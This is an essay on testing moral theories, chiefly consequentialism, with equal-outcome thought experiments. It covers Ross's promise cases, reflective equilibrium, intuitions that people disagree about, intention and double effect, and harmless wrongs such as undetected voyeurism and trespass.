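# Testing moral theories with cases where outcomes are equal but moral judgments differ

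## How equal-outcome cases are used to test a moral theory

An equal-outcome case is a thought experiment used to test whether one of two acts can be morally worse when their consequences are equally good or bad. Suppose a guest can turn down a dinner invitation with a true excuse or a false one. Nobody will ever find out which it was, and everybody will be equally well off either way. If the false excuse still seems worse, a moral theory that judges acts only by their consequences appears to leave out something morally relevant.

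Theories of that sort are called consequentialist. In the standard form, an act's rightness depends only on how good its outcome is compared with the outcomes of the alternatives, though some variants consider the consequences of a general rule instead of those of the single act. Utilitarianism is the version that measures outcomes by everyone's well-being, counted equally. Its classic proponents, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. G. E. Moore kept the structure but added knowledge and beauty to the list of goods, a position called ideal utilitarianism. J. J. C. Smart, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), roughly expressed the difference between Mill and Moore in algebra. For Mill, pleasantness works like x in the product x × y × z, so an experience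 without pleasure has no value. For Moore, it works more like x in (x + 1) × y × z, so an experience without pleasure can still have some value. This difference affects the test, because two acts that produce the same amount of pleasure have equal outcomes for Bentham but perhaps not for Moore.

The traditional opponents are the ethical intuitionists, who think that we know some moral truths by reflection alone, without deriving them from other truths. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, traces the school from Samuel Clarke in the early eighteenth century to W. D. Ross in the twentieth. Its members typically believed in several basic duties, none of which reduces to promoting the good. Ross compared the moral convictions of thoughtful people to the sense-perceptions on which natural science rests. On this view, our convictions about particular cases count for or against a theory that has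 implications for those cases.

### Intuitions, considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

These convictions are mostly moral intuitions, judgments that something is right or wrong which seem true without our inferring them from a theory. McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, points out that they need not be immediate, since a complicated case, like a complicated painting, may take long study before any verdict arises. Michael Huemer's *Ethical Intuitionism* defines an intuition slightly differently, as a way things seem to us before reasoning rather than a judgment. The difference is useful here because something can seem true to a person who does not believe it. For example, a utilitarian can admit that the false excuse seems worse and still deny that it is worse.

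Only some intuitions count as evidence for or against a moral theory. John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) set seven conditions for what he called a considered judgment. Among them, the judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict, must have looked carefully into the facts, and must feel certain. Other competent judges must reach the same verdict on similar cases. The judge must also not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, since otherwise the test would be circular. For example, if a utilitarian judges the two excuses equally acceptable because total well-being is the same on both sides, that judgment is not evidence for or against utilitarianism.

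Rawls at first required a real conflict of interests and excluded all judgments on hypothetical cases, preferring problems that people had met in ordinary life and had time to think about. Taken literally, this condition would disqualify nearly every equal-outcome case, because philosophers make them up. His later account was looser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, *A Theory of Justice* (1971) requires the judge to have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. Philosophers who use the method now routinely argue from thought experiments. Here, a considered judgment is an intuition that survives calm reflection by someone with adequate information and no personal stake.

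The method is called reflective equilibrium. We adjust our principles and our judgments about cases to each other until they cohere. The method originated in logic. According to an earlier version of the Stanford entry, Nelson Goodman proposed in 1955 that we justify rules of inference by checking them against particular inferences we accept, and correct those inferences when they break a rule we refuse to give up. Rawls had described something similar for ethics in 1951, and he named the method in 1971.

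The same entry gives an example of people revising a moral judgment. Many people first believe that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages but doesn't change race, so a policy that treats the old and the young differently need not treat one person worse than another if it applies over whole lifetimes. Noticing this leads some of them to change their minds about rationing by age.

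If we adjust only our initial judgments and the principles that fit them, we reach a narrow equilibrium, and a utilitarian and a Kantian might each reach their own. Rawls and Norman Daniels wanted a wide one. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, first published in 1979, Daniels (2010) objected to the common picture of a moral theory as a set of judgments plus some principles that generate them, because it is hard to see what could justify such a theory unless the judgments are privileged from the start. He therefore added background theories, for instance about what persons are or how human psychology works. With these included, a finding about where a judgment comes from can affect how much weight it deserves.

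Most moral philosophers work this way, including many utilitarians, although some, such as Richard Hare and Richard Brandt, deny that judgments about cases have this authority. Under reflective equilibrium, any judgment can be revised, so when a theory conflicts with a judgment about a case, either the theory or the judgment has to change.

### The argument

Written out, the test is short:

1. Act A and act B have equally good outcomes.
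2. If their outcomes are equally good, the theory implies that A and B have the same moral status.
3. A and B do not have the same moral status, because one is worse.
4. Therefore the theory is false.

Two acts with the "same status" may both be right or both be wrong. On the plain version of the theory in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, acts that tie for best are all right, but A and B are both wrong if some third option would have turned out better. Scalar versions rank acts as better or worse without calling them right or wrong, so on those versions neither A nor B is better than the other.

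The argument is valid, so a defender of the theory has to reject one of its premises. Some critics question whether the outcomes are equal. They doubt that a story can change one morally interesting feature and keep everything else the same, or that readers believe the stipulation that nobody will ever find out.

Other consequentialists accept the case as described but deny that their theory gives both acts the same status. Rule consequentialists, for example, judge an act by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, so two acts with identical effects can differ if only one of them breaks a good rule. *Consequentialism* (2020) describes a more ambitious group, the "consequentializers", who let the value of an outcome depend on who is acting and argue that every plausible moral theory can then take a consequentialist form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*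 divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, so a theorist facing a problem case can drop one claim and keep the others.

The remaining option is to reject the verdict that the two acts differ morally. Philosophers who trust general principles more than reactions to cases will say that the acts are morally equivalent, even if they feel different. Psychological evidence also matters here, both on what people judge and on whether their answers change with the wording or order of the cases.

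"Equal" outcomes can mean outcomes that are equal by the theory's own measure or outcomes that are equal in well-being. In the first sense, it follows almost by definition for the simpler theories that acts with equal outcomes have equal status, but it is difficult to show that the outcomes really are equal by that measure. In the second sense, an author can simply stipulate that the outcomes are equal, but a theory that values things other than well-being may have no trouble with the case. In the dinner case, the host who hears the false excuse ends up with a false belief. A consequentialist who thinks false beliefs are bad in themselves can condemn the lie on that ground alone, even though it hurts nobody, so the case tests Bentham's theory but not this one.

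### When does a pair really test the theory?

Many pairs that look like counterexamples are nothing of the kind. Four distinctions sort them out.

The first thing to check in an equal-outcome case is whether the two acts are options in one choice or the acts of two people in different situations. This matters because consequentialism compares an act with what that agent could have done instead on that occasion. For example, suppose two lifeguards each save one swimmer. The first could reach only one, but the second had a boat and could have saved five. The results are the same, yet any maximizing consequentialist will say that the first lifeguard acted rightly and the second did not. So if we judge the second rescue to be worse, we are agreeing with the theory. Smart avoided this problem by imagining one agent who has only A and B to choose from and knows the total consequences of each. A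 case with two agents can still work, but the author has to match their alternatives as well as their results.

The test also depends on whether the theory concerns actual or expected outcomes. The Stanford entry on consequentialism describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Alice acted wrongly if we judge her act by its actual consequences, but not if we judge it by the consequences she could reasonably have expected. We calculate an expected outcome by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products, so a 50% chance of some good counts half as much as the good itself. Two acts can have equal actual outcomes but very different expected outcomes, or the reverse.

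A third complication is whether the outcome includes the act. The Internet Encyclopedia defines the consequences of an action as everything it brings about, together with the action itself. Suppose each excuse leaves the guest and host with 10 units of well-being between them, and telling a lie has a value of −1 in itself. Then the false excuse has a total of 9 and the true one a total of 10, so the outcomes aren't equal. Smart pointed out that if "the state of having just kept a promise" may count as part of the outcome, then someone who thinks we should keep promises simply because they are promises is a utilitarian, and calling oneself a utilitarian no longer means anything. His worry seems right as far as this test is concerned. Equal-outcome cases can't refute a theory that can put any feature of an act into its outcome, but only because such a theory no longer rules anything out.

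Finally, a verdict may concern the act or the person. Some utilitarians concede that Alice acted wrongly but add that nobody should blame her, since her motives were good and she could not have foreseen the crash. Miller (2019) gives a similar case in *Ignorance and Blame*. If someone has secretly swapped my sugar for arsenic, I am blameless when I put it in your tea. Conversely, a person who acts with a terrible motive may deserve blame even if the act does no harm. Philosophers disagree about whether motives and intentions bear on the act or the person. In *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, Cavanaugh reports that Elizabeth Anscombe thought the difference between intending a result and merely foreseeing it was crucial for evaluating acts, while Judith Jarvis Thomson replied that it bears on how we evaluate agents. If Thomson is right, when two cases have equal outcomes and differ only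 in intention, the acts have the same moral status but one agent is worse, which a consequentialist can accept.

### Poison and sugar

One example involves all the distinctions about alternatives, expectations and blame. Psychologists have tested versions of it on ordinary people. Martin and Nora are each making coffee for a friend. Martin wants his friend dead. He stirs in a spoonful of white powder from a jar labeled as poison, but the jar holds sugar. Nora stirs in a spoonful of sugar from a jar she filled herself. Both friends enjoy their coffee, and nobody learns what Martin tried to do.

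The numbers are invented. Black coffee is worth 0 to the friend, sweetened coffee +1 and poisoned coffee −1,000. Martin and Nora have the same two options, which are to stir in the powder or leave the coffee black. Martin's evidence, including the label, makes it 95% likely that his jar contains poison, while Nora is certain that hers does not.

| | Martin | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the jar | sugar | sugar |
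| Probability of poison, on the agent's evidence | 0.95 | 0 |
| Actual value of stirring | +1 | +1 |
| Expected value of stirring | −949.95 | +1 |
| Value of leaving the coffee black | 0 | 0 |

Martin's expected value is 0.95 × (−1,000) + 0.05 × 1 = −949.95.

A theory of actual outcomes implies that both acts are right, since +1 is better than 0 in each case. A theory of expected outcomes implies that Nora's act is right and Martin's is badly wrong. The story therefore tests only the first theory, because the judgment that Martin's act is worse than Nora's is consistent with the second.

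"Expected" is ambiguous, though. Suppose instead that Martin's jar is clearly labelled as sugar and he misreads it in his excitement. He still foresees and intends a death, so a theory about foreseen or intended consequences still condemns the act. But he could reasonably have foreseen that the coffee would just be sweet, so a theory about foreseeable consequences does not condemn it. A theory based on objective probability does not condemn the act in either version of the story, because the sugar had no chance of poisoning anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia makes the same point with a machine that always tosses heads. Someone who does not know this should put the chance of heads at 50%, while the objective chance is 100%.

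Someone who judges acts by their actual outcomes can also reply that Martin's act was right, but only in the sense that no alternative would have turned out better. On this view, Martin is still a would-be murderer whom we should blame and keep from trying again. This is less strange than it first sounds, because a bystander who knew what was in the jar would have had no reason to knock the cup out of the friend's hand. Still, many people will feel that what Martin did was wrong, whatever we say about his character, and for them the reply doesn't address the act they were judging.

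To challenge a theory of expected outcomes, a case has to make the expected outcomes equal as well as the actual ones, preferably for one person facing one choice. In Ross's cases about promises, which come close to this design, someone who knows what will follow either way has to decide whether to keep his word.

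## The intuitionist case from promises

The classic argument from promises is in the second chapter of Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross argues against Moore's ideal utilitarianism instead of Bentham's theory because both hold that the right act produces the most good and disagree only about what is good. If the claim they share is false, both theories are false, and Ross can argue against it without first settling what is good. He therefore states his examples in units of good, whatever good includes, so that the outcomes are equal by the theory's own measure.

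Ross starts from an exception that everyone accepts. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the appointment to prevent a serious accident. Moore would explain this by saying that preventing the accident does more good. Ross's explanation is that we have a duty to keep promises and a duty to relieve distress, and that here the duty to relieve distress is more pressing. Both explanations fit this case, so Ross needs another in which they lead to different judgments.

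Suppose an agent expects to produce as much good by keeping a promise as by helping someone to whom he has promised nothing. Ross says that he "should not hesitate" to regard keeping the promise as his duty. If only the amount of good mattered, either act would be permissible. The case avoids the trouble with Martin and Nora because it involves one person making one choice, and he expects equal good from either act. But Moore could let promises break ties and still deny that a promise has any weight against even a little extra good.

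### 1,000 units against 1,001

Ross blocks this by adding one unit to the good that breaking the promise would produce. Keeping a promise to A would give A 1,000 units of good, while some other act would give 1,001 units to B, to whom the agent has promised nothing. All the other consequences are equal in value. Moore's theory implies that the agent must help B. Ross doubts that anyone would find this self-evident, and thinks only a much greater difference would justify breaking the promise.

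Ross then changes the beneficiary. The agent has promised A a particular service worth 1,000 units, but could do something else for A worth 1,001. Both acts would now benefit A, who would be slightly better off if the agent broke his word. Ross still thinks the promise holds. In real life the agent would ask A, who would probably take the better offer and release him from the promise, so the reader has to imagine that A has not done so.

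The remaining version involves no promise. A is a very good man, B is a very bad one, and the agent can give 1,000 units to A or 1,001 to B. Ross thinks a duty of justice favors A. This version is much weaker than the other two, because elsewhere in the chapter Ross counts happiness in proportion to virtue as itself a good. If it is one, benefiting the better man adds to the total good, the two outcomes are no longer worth 1,000 and 1,001, and a follower of Moore with the same list of goods could agree with Ross about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) points out that he never quite settled whether justice is a duty or a good, so the argument has to rest on the promise cases.

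Ross uses these cases only to show that there is no *self-evident* connection between an act's being right and its being "optimific", meaning that it produces the best possible consequences. Moore believed that we see this connection immediately and cannot prove it. Ross adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has tried to deduce it from anything else. Nor could anyone establish it by observation, since that would mean tracing the effects of a great many right acts into an unending future. Moore then has no grounds for his principle, though it could still be true. Ross plainly thinks it is false too, but to show that, he needs the judgments about these cases to be correct.

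### The reply from general trust

Utilitarians can reply that Ross has left out most of the consequences. Breaking a promise disappoints the person who relied on it and makes people in general a little less willing to trust promises, on which commercial credit and much else depend. Keeping one strengthens that trust. If these effects add x units when the promise is kept and remove y units when it is broken, the totals to compare are 1,000 + x and 1,001 − y. If x + y is greater than 1, the utilitarian can agree with Ross that the promise should be kept.

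Ross answers by raising the rival good. Whatever x and y are, some amount of good is larger than their sum. Call it x + y + z, where z is as small as you like. Let the immediate good of breaking the promise be 1,000 + x + y + z. After subtracting the damage y, its net value is 1,000 + x + z, which beats the promise by exactly z. With invented values of 20 for x, 30 for y and 1 for z, the totals look like this:

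| | Keeping the promise | Breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Original case, ignoring trust | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Original case, counting trust | 1,020 | 971 |
| Rival good raised to 1,051, counting trust | 1,020 | 1,021 |

In the last row the utilitarian has counted every effect on trust and must still conclude that the agent should break his word for the sake of one unit. The reply from trust therefore moves the point at which the theory conflicts with Ross's verdict, but it doesn't remove the conflict. To resist, the utilitarian has to accept that a promise gives way to the slightest net gain, or else find some further bad effect that the sum has missed. (Some later consequentialists add that breaking a promise is bad in itself.)

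Ross also suspects that utilitarians exaggerate how much a single broken promise affects public confidence, and he describes a case in which breaking one cannot affect public confidence at all. Two men are dying with nobody else around, and one has made the other a promise that he can still fulfill before he dies. Nobody will survive to trust promises any more or less, so x and y are both zero, at least for effects on general trust. Ross thinks that the duty remains, and that anyone who disagrees has probably not reflected on what a promise is.

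But the dying man could still be disappointed. In *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), Ross removed that possibility too. A dying man entrusts his property to a friend, who promises to pass it on to a third person. The third person knows nothing about the promise, the dying man will never learn what happened, and general confidence in promises will not suffer. Someone else could make better use of the property, but Ross calls it "outrageous" to give it to that person instead.

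### How a promise can bind and still be outweighed

A theory on which promises always bind would explain these verdicts but fail in the accident case. Ross thinks Kant's theory has this problem because it allows no exceptions to the duties of keeping promises and telling the truth. His solution is the idea of a *prima facie duty*, a consideration that would make an act our duty if no weightier consideration opposed it. He lists seven kinds: fidelity to promises, reparation for wrongs we have done, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others. He doesn't claim the list is complete, and he later folds justice and self-improvement into the general duty to produce good.

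Ross apologized for the term "prima facie duty." "Prima facie" suggests a first impression that might turn out to be wrong, while he meant a real feature of the situation. "Duty" is misleading too, since a prima facie duty may not be what we ought to do in the end. He compared it to a force in physics. Gravity pulls a body in one direction, but where the body goes depends on all the forces acting on it. Similarly, an act tends to be right because it keeps a promise and tends to be wrong because it leaves somebody in distress, and whether it is right overall depends on everything about it. For Ross, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

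A simple calculation shows how this yields the verdicts. Let w be the weight of the promise, measured in the same units as good. On Moore's theory, w is always zero. Keeping the promise has 1,000 + w in its favor and helping B has 1,001, so keeping the promise is right whenever w is greater than 1. When the goods are equal, any w above zero is enough. When Ross raises the rival good so that it is larger by z, w has to exceed z. Breaking the promise to prevent the accident is right because preventing it does far more good than the appointment and the promise are worth together.

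Ross would not have accepted the formula, since he thought that no general rule fixes how much a prima facie duty weighs. In his view, we can only study the situation as fully as possible and judge. John Rawls later complained that a view like this is "half a conception" because it offers no method for settling conflicts. Ross's answer was that Moore also has no formula for deciding whether some amount of knowledge is better than some amount of pleasure. This seems fair against Moore, though a hedonist, who has only one kind of good to measure, can escape it, at least in principle.

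Henry Sidgwick had argued that no deontological principle (a principle of duty that doesn't rest on good results) meets the conditions for a self-evident truth. Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, replies that this critique fails largely because Sidgwick had no clear grasp of prima facie duty. One of Sidgwick's conditions was that self-evident principles must be consistent with one another. "Always keep your promises" and "always relieve distress" fail this condition because they conflict when someone comes across an accident on the way to an appointment. The corresponding prima facie duties are consistent, because the promise can count in favor of going on while the victims' distress counts in favor of stopping. Ross thought our feelings support this view, since even when we are right to break a promise, we feel some compunction and think we should make it up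 to the other person.

### Does a promise count when nothing good comes of it?

Present-day intuitionists usually describe prima facie duties as moral reasons, but they disagree about what kind of reason a promise provides. In a review of David Phillips's *Rossian Ethics*, Stratton-Lake discusses Phillips's proposal that a promise strengthens a reason I already have, but is not a reason by itself. For example, if an act would benefit you, I already have a reason to do it, and my promise makes that reason stronger. Stratton-Lake objects that for Ross, the promise is what makes it right to do what I promised. A fact that explains why I ought to do something must also give me a reason to do it, so the promise has to be a reason in its own right.

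The difference shows up when the promised act does no good, because then there is nothing to strengthen. Oliver Johnson, a critic of Ross, imagined a man who does not believe in an afterlife and promises a dying friend that he will have him cremated. Johnson thought the man was obviously bound by his promise. But Ross wrote that when we feel bound by a promise, we think keeping it will bring some pleasure or satisfaction to the person we made it to, and this friend will be dead by the time the promise is kept. Ross's own case of the entrusted property raises the same difficulty. Skelton, in *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)*, suggests three replies. Ross could say that satisfying the dead man's interest is good, or that it benefits him without being good in itself, or he could stop requiring that a kept promise produce any good. Dropping the requirement looks best, because none of the arithmetic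 depends on it and Stratton-Lake's view makes it unnecessary.

In 1932 W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, an ideal utilitarian, challenged the intuitionists with promises that seem to lapse when keeping them would be pointless. Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin by tomorrow afternoon, but Peter then falls ill and will never be able to play again. A rich miser pretends to be a pauper and gets someone to promise him money. A genuinely poor man gets a similar promise and becomes rich before the payment is due. (In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he wins a lottery.) In all three cases it seems that the promise need not be kept, or at least that the reason to keep it is very weak.

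Ross replied that promises carry unstated conditions. Peter and Chuck both assumed that Peter would be able to play, the miser broke the implied agreement to speak truthfully, and the donor had really promised to pay a *poor* man. Pickard-Cambridge's side can naturally explain that we read these conditions into promises because keeping the promise would otherwise do no good. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the ideal utilitarian explains these cases better, and the 1,001-unit case is therefore not decisive. That seems right about the violin and the miser. But those examples concern whether a promise is in force, and Ross's arithmetic is about how much weight it has once it is. Usefulness could determine the terms of promises even if a valid promise has some weight of its own.

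### Convictions as data

The argument so far rests on what "we really think", as Ross put it, and a utilitarian may ask why that should decide anything. Ross answers that the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" are the data of ethics, as sense-experience is the data of physics. He also points out a difference. Physics should not be based on what educated people believe about matter before they study it, because those beliefs are interpretations of sense-experience and a physicist can go back to the experience itself. In ethics there is nothing further to go back to, because our only access to what is right is by thinking about it. He concludes that we should test moral theories against these convictions and not the other way round.

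He put limits on this. Some convictions are illusions, just as some perceptions are, and we should give up a conviction when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection, but not merely because it conflicts with a theory. He admitted that some of his own moral convictions were only fallible opinions about how certain institutions work. He even allowed that some of our strongest repulsions might be relics of forgotten taboos, which is close to what is now called a debunking argument. But he did claim to know some principles, such as that a promise counts in favor of keeping it, and he compared these to mathematical axioms. A child learns that two matches and two matches make four, then that the same is true of balls, and eventually sees that two and two must always make four. A principle can therefore be self-evident without being obvious to everyone who hears it.

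The most important limit Ross placed on moral knowledge is awkward for his own argument. He held that we are certain only of general principles about prima facie duty, and that a judgment about what to do in a particular case, all things considered, is never more than "probable opinion". His verdict on the case of 1,000 against 1,001 units of good is a judgment of this kind. The argument is safer if it rests on the weaker claim that a promise counts for something apart from its results. Ross thought we know this principle, and it is incompatible with Moore's theory however much weight a promise has. The equal-good case may be enough to support this weaker claim.

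Moore cannot easily reject the method, because he arrived at his list of goods in the same way, by reflecting on what seems good in itself. A hedonist like Bentham, who wants to reform common morality, has less reason to accept it. Ross could only tell such a person that he had honestly tried to stop believing in the special force of promises and had failed, and that he expected most people to find the same. There is also some tension in Ross's appeal to ordinary opinion, since he sometimes speaks for the "plain man" and sometimes for the thoughtful and well educated. If reflection can correct the plain man's opinions, then his likely surprise at Moore's theory is only a weak objection to it.

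### Can anyone picture one extra unit?

No one could detect a difference of one part in a thousand between two amounts of happiness or knowledge. Ross assumed only that good comes in definite amounts, but denied that we can measure them exactly. A reader who hears "1,000 or 1,001" may picture two equal benefits and repeat the verdict from the equal-good case. Habit may also influence the verdict. People who often misjudge results by far more than a tenth of a percent do well to keep their promises when the margin looks that thin, and they may be unable to set this habit aside even when told that the figures are certain.

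Ross also doesn't say how big a unit is. If it is a minute of mild enjoyment, the extra unit is trivial and his verdict is easy to accept. If it is a human life, keeping the promise means that 1,000 people live when 1,001 could have, and many readers will hesitate. The ratio is the same in both cases, but the promise has to outweigh the difference, which is much larger in the second. Ross's theory can allow for this, since any promise has only limited weight, but the verdict clearly depends on the size of the unit as well as the numbers.

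The example works better if people can imagine the surplus. Bedke has someone promise to help a friend move apartments and then find that he could do slightly more good elsewhere. Suppose that his help would save the friend three hours of work, or save a stranger three hours and ten minutes. If the promise had no weight of its own and the side effects were equal, the extra ten minutes would decide whom he should help, and they don't seem to. But the story is so familiar that readers find it hard to ignore side effects such as the friend's annoyance. The deathbed stories remove the annoyance, but they are much less like any promise that most readers have made.

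### When other people lack the intuition

*Ethical Theories and Controversial Intuitions* (2023) reports a small survey in which 23% of 77 respondents, or about 18, did not share Ross's intuition about a modern version of his case. In this version, Alice is very old and will die tomorrow. She has promised Becky that she will give $1,000 to Becky's favorite charity, which can't accept more than that. An equally effective charity accepts nothing below $1,001. Alice can afford only one of the two donations, and nobody will ever find out which she made.

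The article concludes that we may not be able to use such cases to support a theory of why acts are right. It proposes that fitting an intuition counts in favor of such a theory only if almost everyone who understands the issue shares the intuition. The main argument uses Ross's own comparison with science against him. If other experimenters repeat an observation and get a different result, a theory gains nothing from explaining the observation until someone accounts for the difference. A bare majority isn't enough, since majorities have been wrong or changed their minds about many moral questions. An intuition can still qualify despite some dissent if most people share it and there is good reason to think the dissenters are mistaken or confused. Some such explanation is likely if only one person in a hundred disagrees, but harder to assume if nearly one in four does. The proposal applies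 only to explanatory theories, and it leaves open whether Ross could be justified in privately believing his own verdict.

Intuitionists have several replies. One that Bedke discusses is that people who disagree about a case often agree about which considerations matter and differ only about how much weight each has. This reply works well for the accident on the way to an appointment. It works less well for Alice, because anyone who thinks her promise counts but would still have her give $1,001 must think it counts for less than a dollar. It seems more likely that many of the 18 gave the promise no weight, unless they misunderstood the question.

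Surveys also record what people conclude about a case, which, as Bedke points out, may differ from how it seems to them. It could seem to a convinced consequentialist that Alice should keep her promise, even if they answer that she should give $1,001, so the 23% may overstate how many people lack the intuition. Other intuitionists, including Robert Audi and David Enoch, suggest that someone's failure to share an intuition can be evidence that they are a worse judge of the matter. That may sometimes be true, but utilitarians can say the same about Ross, so this argument supports neither side without independent evidence of who judges better.

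Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares trusting one's own intuition when other people's differ to relying on one thermometer from a box of a hundred, some known to be faulty. Bedke thinks the comparison goes too far, because another person's report that things look different does not always give me reason to distrust my own eyes. An intuition can still be some evidence for the person who has it, though disagreement may weaken or cancel it.

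The 2023 article's standard would also create a problem for Ross's opponents. Its author asked 196 people whether we should sometimes keep our agreements, and 99% said yes, but this doesn't help us choose between the theories, because a utilitarian can explain it as easily as Ross can. The convictions that separate the theories are mostly controversial. If Ross can't appeal to his verdict on the promise, Moore can't appeal to the self-evidence of his principle either, since most of the people who considered Alice's choice rejected what the principle implies.

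## Deliberate wrongs and harmless wrongs

Ross's argument depends on how much weight a reader gives to promises, and some readers give them none. Other critics of consequentialism use cases that don't involve promises. They compare a death that someone caused on purpose with the same death caused by accident, or they describe a wrong that leaves nobody worse off. If the deliberate killing is the worse act, then a person's aims matter morally as well as the outcome. If some wrongs involve no harm, a utilitarian who looks only at gains and losses in well-being will miss them.

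### Does the agent's aim change the act?

A driver who runs over a pedestrian on purpose seems to do something worse than a driver whose brakes fail, although the pedestrian dies either way. Oliver Wendell Holmes observed in *The Common Law* (1881) that even a dog knows whether someone has kicked it or tripped over it. But this pair doesn't prove much, because only the first driver expected a death. A theory of expected outcomes can therefore distinguish the two drivers, as it could with the poisoned coffee.

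A better pair of cases gives both agents the same expectations. Two pilots each drop a bomb that they know will kill fifty civilians and shorten a war by a month. The first wants to destroy a munitions factory, and the civilians live beside it. The second wants the civilians dead because their deaths will frighten the enemy into surrender. According to the doctrine of double effect, a principle with roots in Catholic moral theology, the first pilot's act may be permissible, but the second's is not, because the second pilot kills the civilians as a means to his end.

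Anscombe and Nagel give reasons to treat the aim as part of the act, and not just as a fact about the pilot. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man pumping poisoned water into a house. Whether he is intentionally poisoning the people inside or only earning his pay depends on why he moves the handle, so a full description of what he is doing must include his purpose. Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), adds that an aim guides what a person does. If the civilians survive the bombing, only the second pilot has a reason to come round again.

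Attitudes may work the same way. Frowe and Parry's *Wrongful Observation* (2019) discusses a thief who takes a black farmer's crops partly because he believes that black people are not entitled to own land. The farmer loses no more than he would to an ordinary thief, but Frowe and Parry think this theft also degrades him. They quote Saba Bazargan-Forward's view that acting on such an attitude is part of the wrong, not merely evidence of what the wrongdoer is like.

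Thomson and T. M. Scanlon both reject consequentialism, yet they deny that intentions generally settle what we may do. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs. She thinks it would be absurd to answer that this depends on his intentions, because he needs to know about the factory, the civilians and the war, and he can't learn about those by examining his intentions. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon explains why we are tempted to think otherwise. We use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticize how someone decided. A bad intention shows that a person decided badly, even if there were good enough reasons for what he did.

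Scanlon also thinks that the two pilots usually differ in more than their intentions. A pilot who bombs civilians to spread terror typically has no military target, and only a military target could have justified the deaths. To test intention alone, both pilots must have the same factory as a target and differ only in whether they hope to destroy it or to kill civilians. It is then hard to believe that only one of them may drop the bomb. A general who learned that a pilot was hoping for civilian deaths might be horrified, but if nobody else could fly the mission, the general would still have no reason to call off a justified raid.

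Thomson's argument is less convincing for other pairs of cases. Suppose an employer has one job and two equally good applicants, one of whom is black. She rejects the black applicant out of contempt, but a coin toss would have had the same result. Many people think her choice is impermissible, apart from what it reveals about her. Scanlon can agree, because he allows that an act's meaning sometimes affects whether it is permissible, and he gives discrimination as an example. So Thomson's argument gives a consequentialist a good reply about bombing, but it does not show that an agent's reasons never affect what she may do.

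### Wrongs that nobody notices

The harmless cases avoid this dispute because they don't need a special intention. In an essay on voyeurism, Boonin (2017) recalls Gerald Foos, a motel owner near Denver who is said to have spied on his guests for decades. Foos told the journalist Gay Talese that this was harmless because the guests didn't know, but once he had told a journalist, they could find out. Philosophers therefore imagine a voyeur who never tells anyone and never gets caught.

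If the guest is unaffected and the voyeur enjoys himself, then watching has a better outcome than not watching by Bentham's measure, so Bentham's theory implies that the voyeur ought to watch. To make the outcomes equal, suppose that he could enjoy a film just as much. The theory then implies that it doesn't matter which he watches, but almost everyone thinks he should watch the film.

Trespass works the same way without the sexual motive. In Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), an intruder lets himself into your house while you are out and takes a nap in your bed. He doesn't damage the lock, and he brings his own sheets and wears a hairnet. You never find out. Ripstein thinks you still have a complaint about what the intruder did, rather than about any effect it had. He would replace Mill's harm principle, which says that society may restrict a person's conduct only to prevent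 harm to others, with another of Mill's ideas, that each person is sovereign over himself. On this view, the intruder wrongs you by using something that was yours to control without asking you.

A skeptic can reply that the nap is wrong only because our society has rules about houses. According to Healey, the philosopher David Owens holds roughly this view, that harmless trespass is a wrong only where there is a convention of property rights. If we imagine a country whose custom lets any tired traveler use an empty bed, the judgment that the nap is wrong mostly disappears. This suggests that the nap is not the purest example, but the simple utilitarian still has to explain why one should respect the convention when breaking it harms no one.

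John Gardner and Stephen Shute use an example that depends much less on convention. *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000) considers a rare case in which the victim never learns of the rape and suffers no later effects, and argues that it is still a grave wrong. They think the wrong consists in using a person as a mere thing. The suffering that normally follows makes the rape worse, but it can't fully explain why rape is wrong. If the victim's reaction were the only thing wrong, the victim would have no reason to react that way. Unlike Ripstein, Gardner and Shute keep the harm principle for criminal law, arguing that leaving such acts legal would cause harm.

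An essay in The Point says that people who discover a betrayal are hurt because someone betrayed them, not because they found out. In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, Richard Posner takes nearly the opposite view. He imagines a woman who learns that a stranger in a remote country saw secretly taken nude photographs of her and then destroyed them. He says this did her no practical harm. Her distress is a real harm, but he compares it to nightmares after a horror film, which are also real but have no rational basis. Posner's position is consistent, but it implies that she has no good reason to be upset, which few people in her place would accept.

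### Harm without any bad experience

A utilitarian need not follow Posner, because the victim may suffer a harm she never feels. Boonin defends this possibility in *Dead Wrong* (2019), a book about whether we can harm the dead. Timmerman (2022) sets out the book's main example in the review *David Boonin*. Carol and Bob have agreed to be faithful. Carol has an affair, but Bob never finds out, and it changes nothing he experiences. Boonin then describes Rob, whose life is exactly like Bob's except that his partner is faithful. If you think Rob's life is going better, you think Carol's affair harmed Bob.

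Boonin argues that the affair harmed Bob by frustrating one of his desires, since he wants Carol to be faithful and not just to seem faithful. Boonin counts only desires about things relevant to the person's own life, because otherwise you could harm me by frustrating my wish about a stranger on another continent. If B wants something relevant to his life to be true and A's act makes it false, then A has harmed B. This principle fits the voyeur case well, because most guests want to have privacy, not just to feel that they have it.

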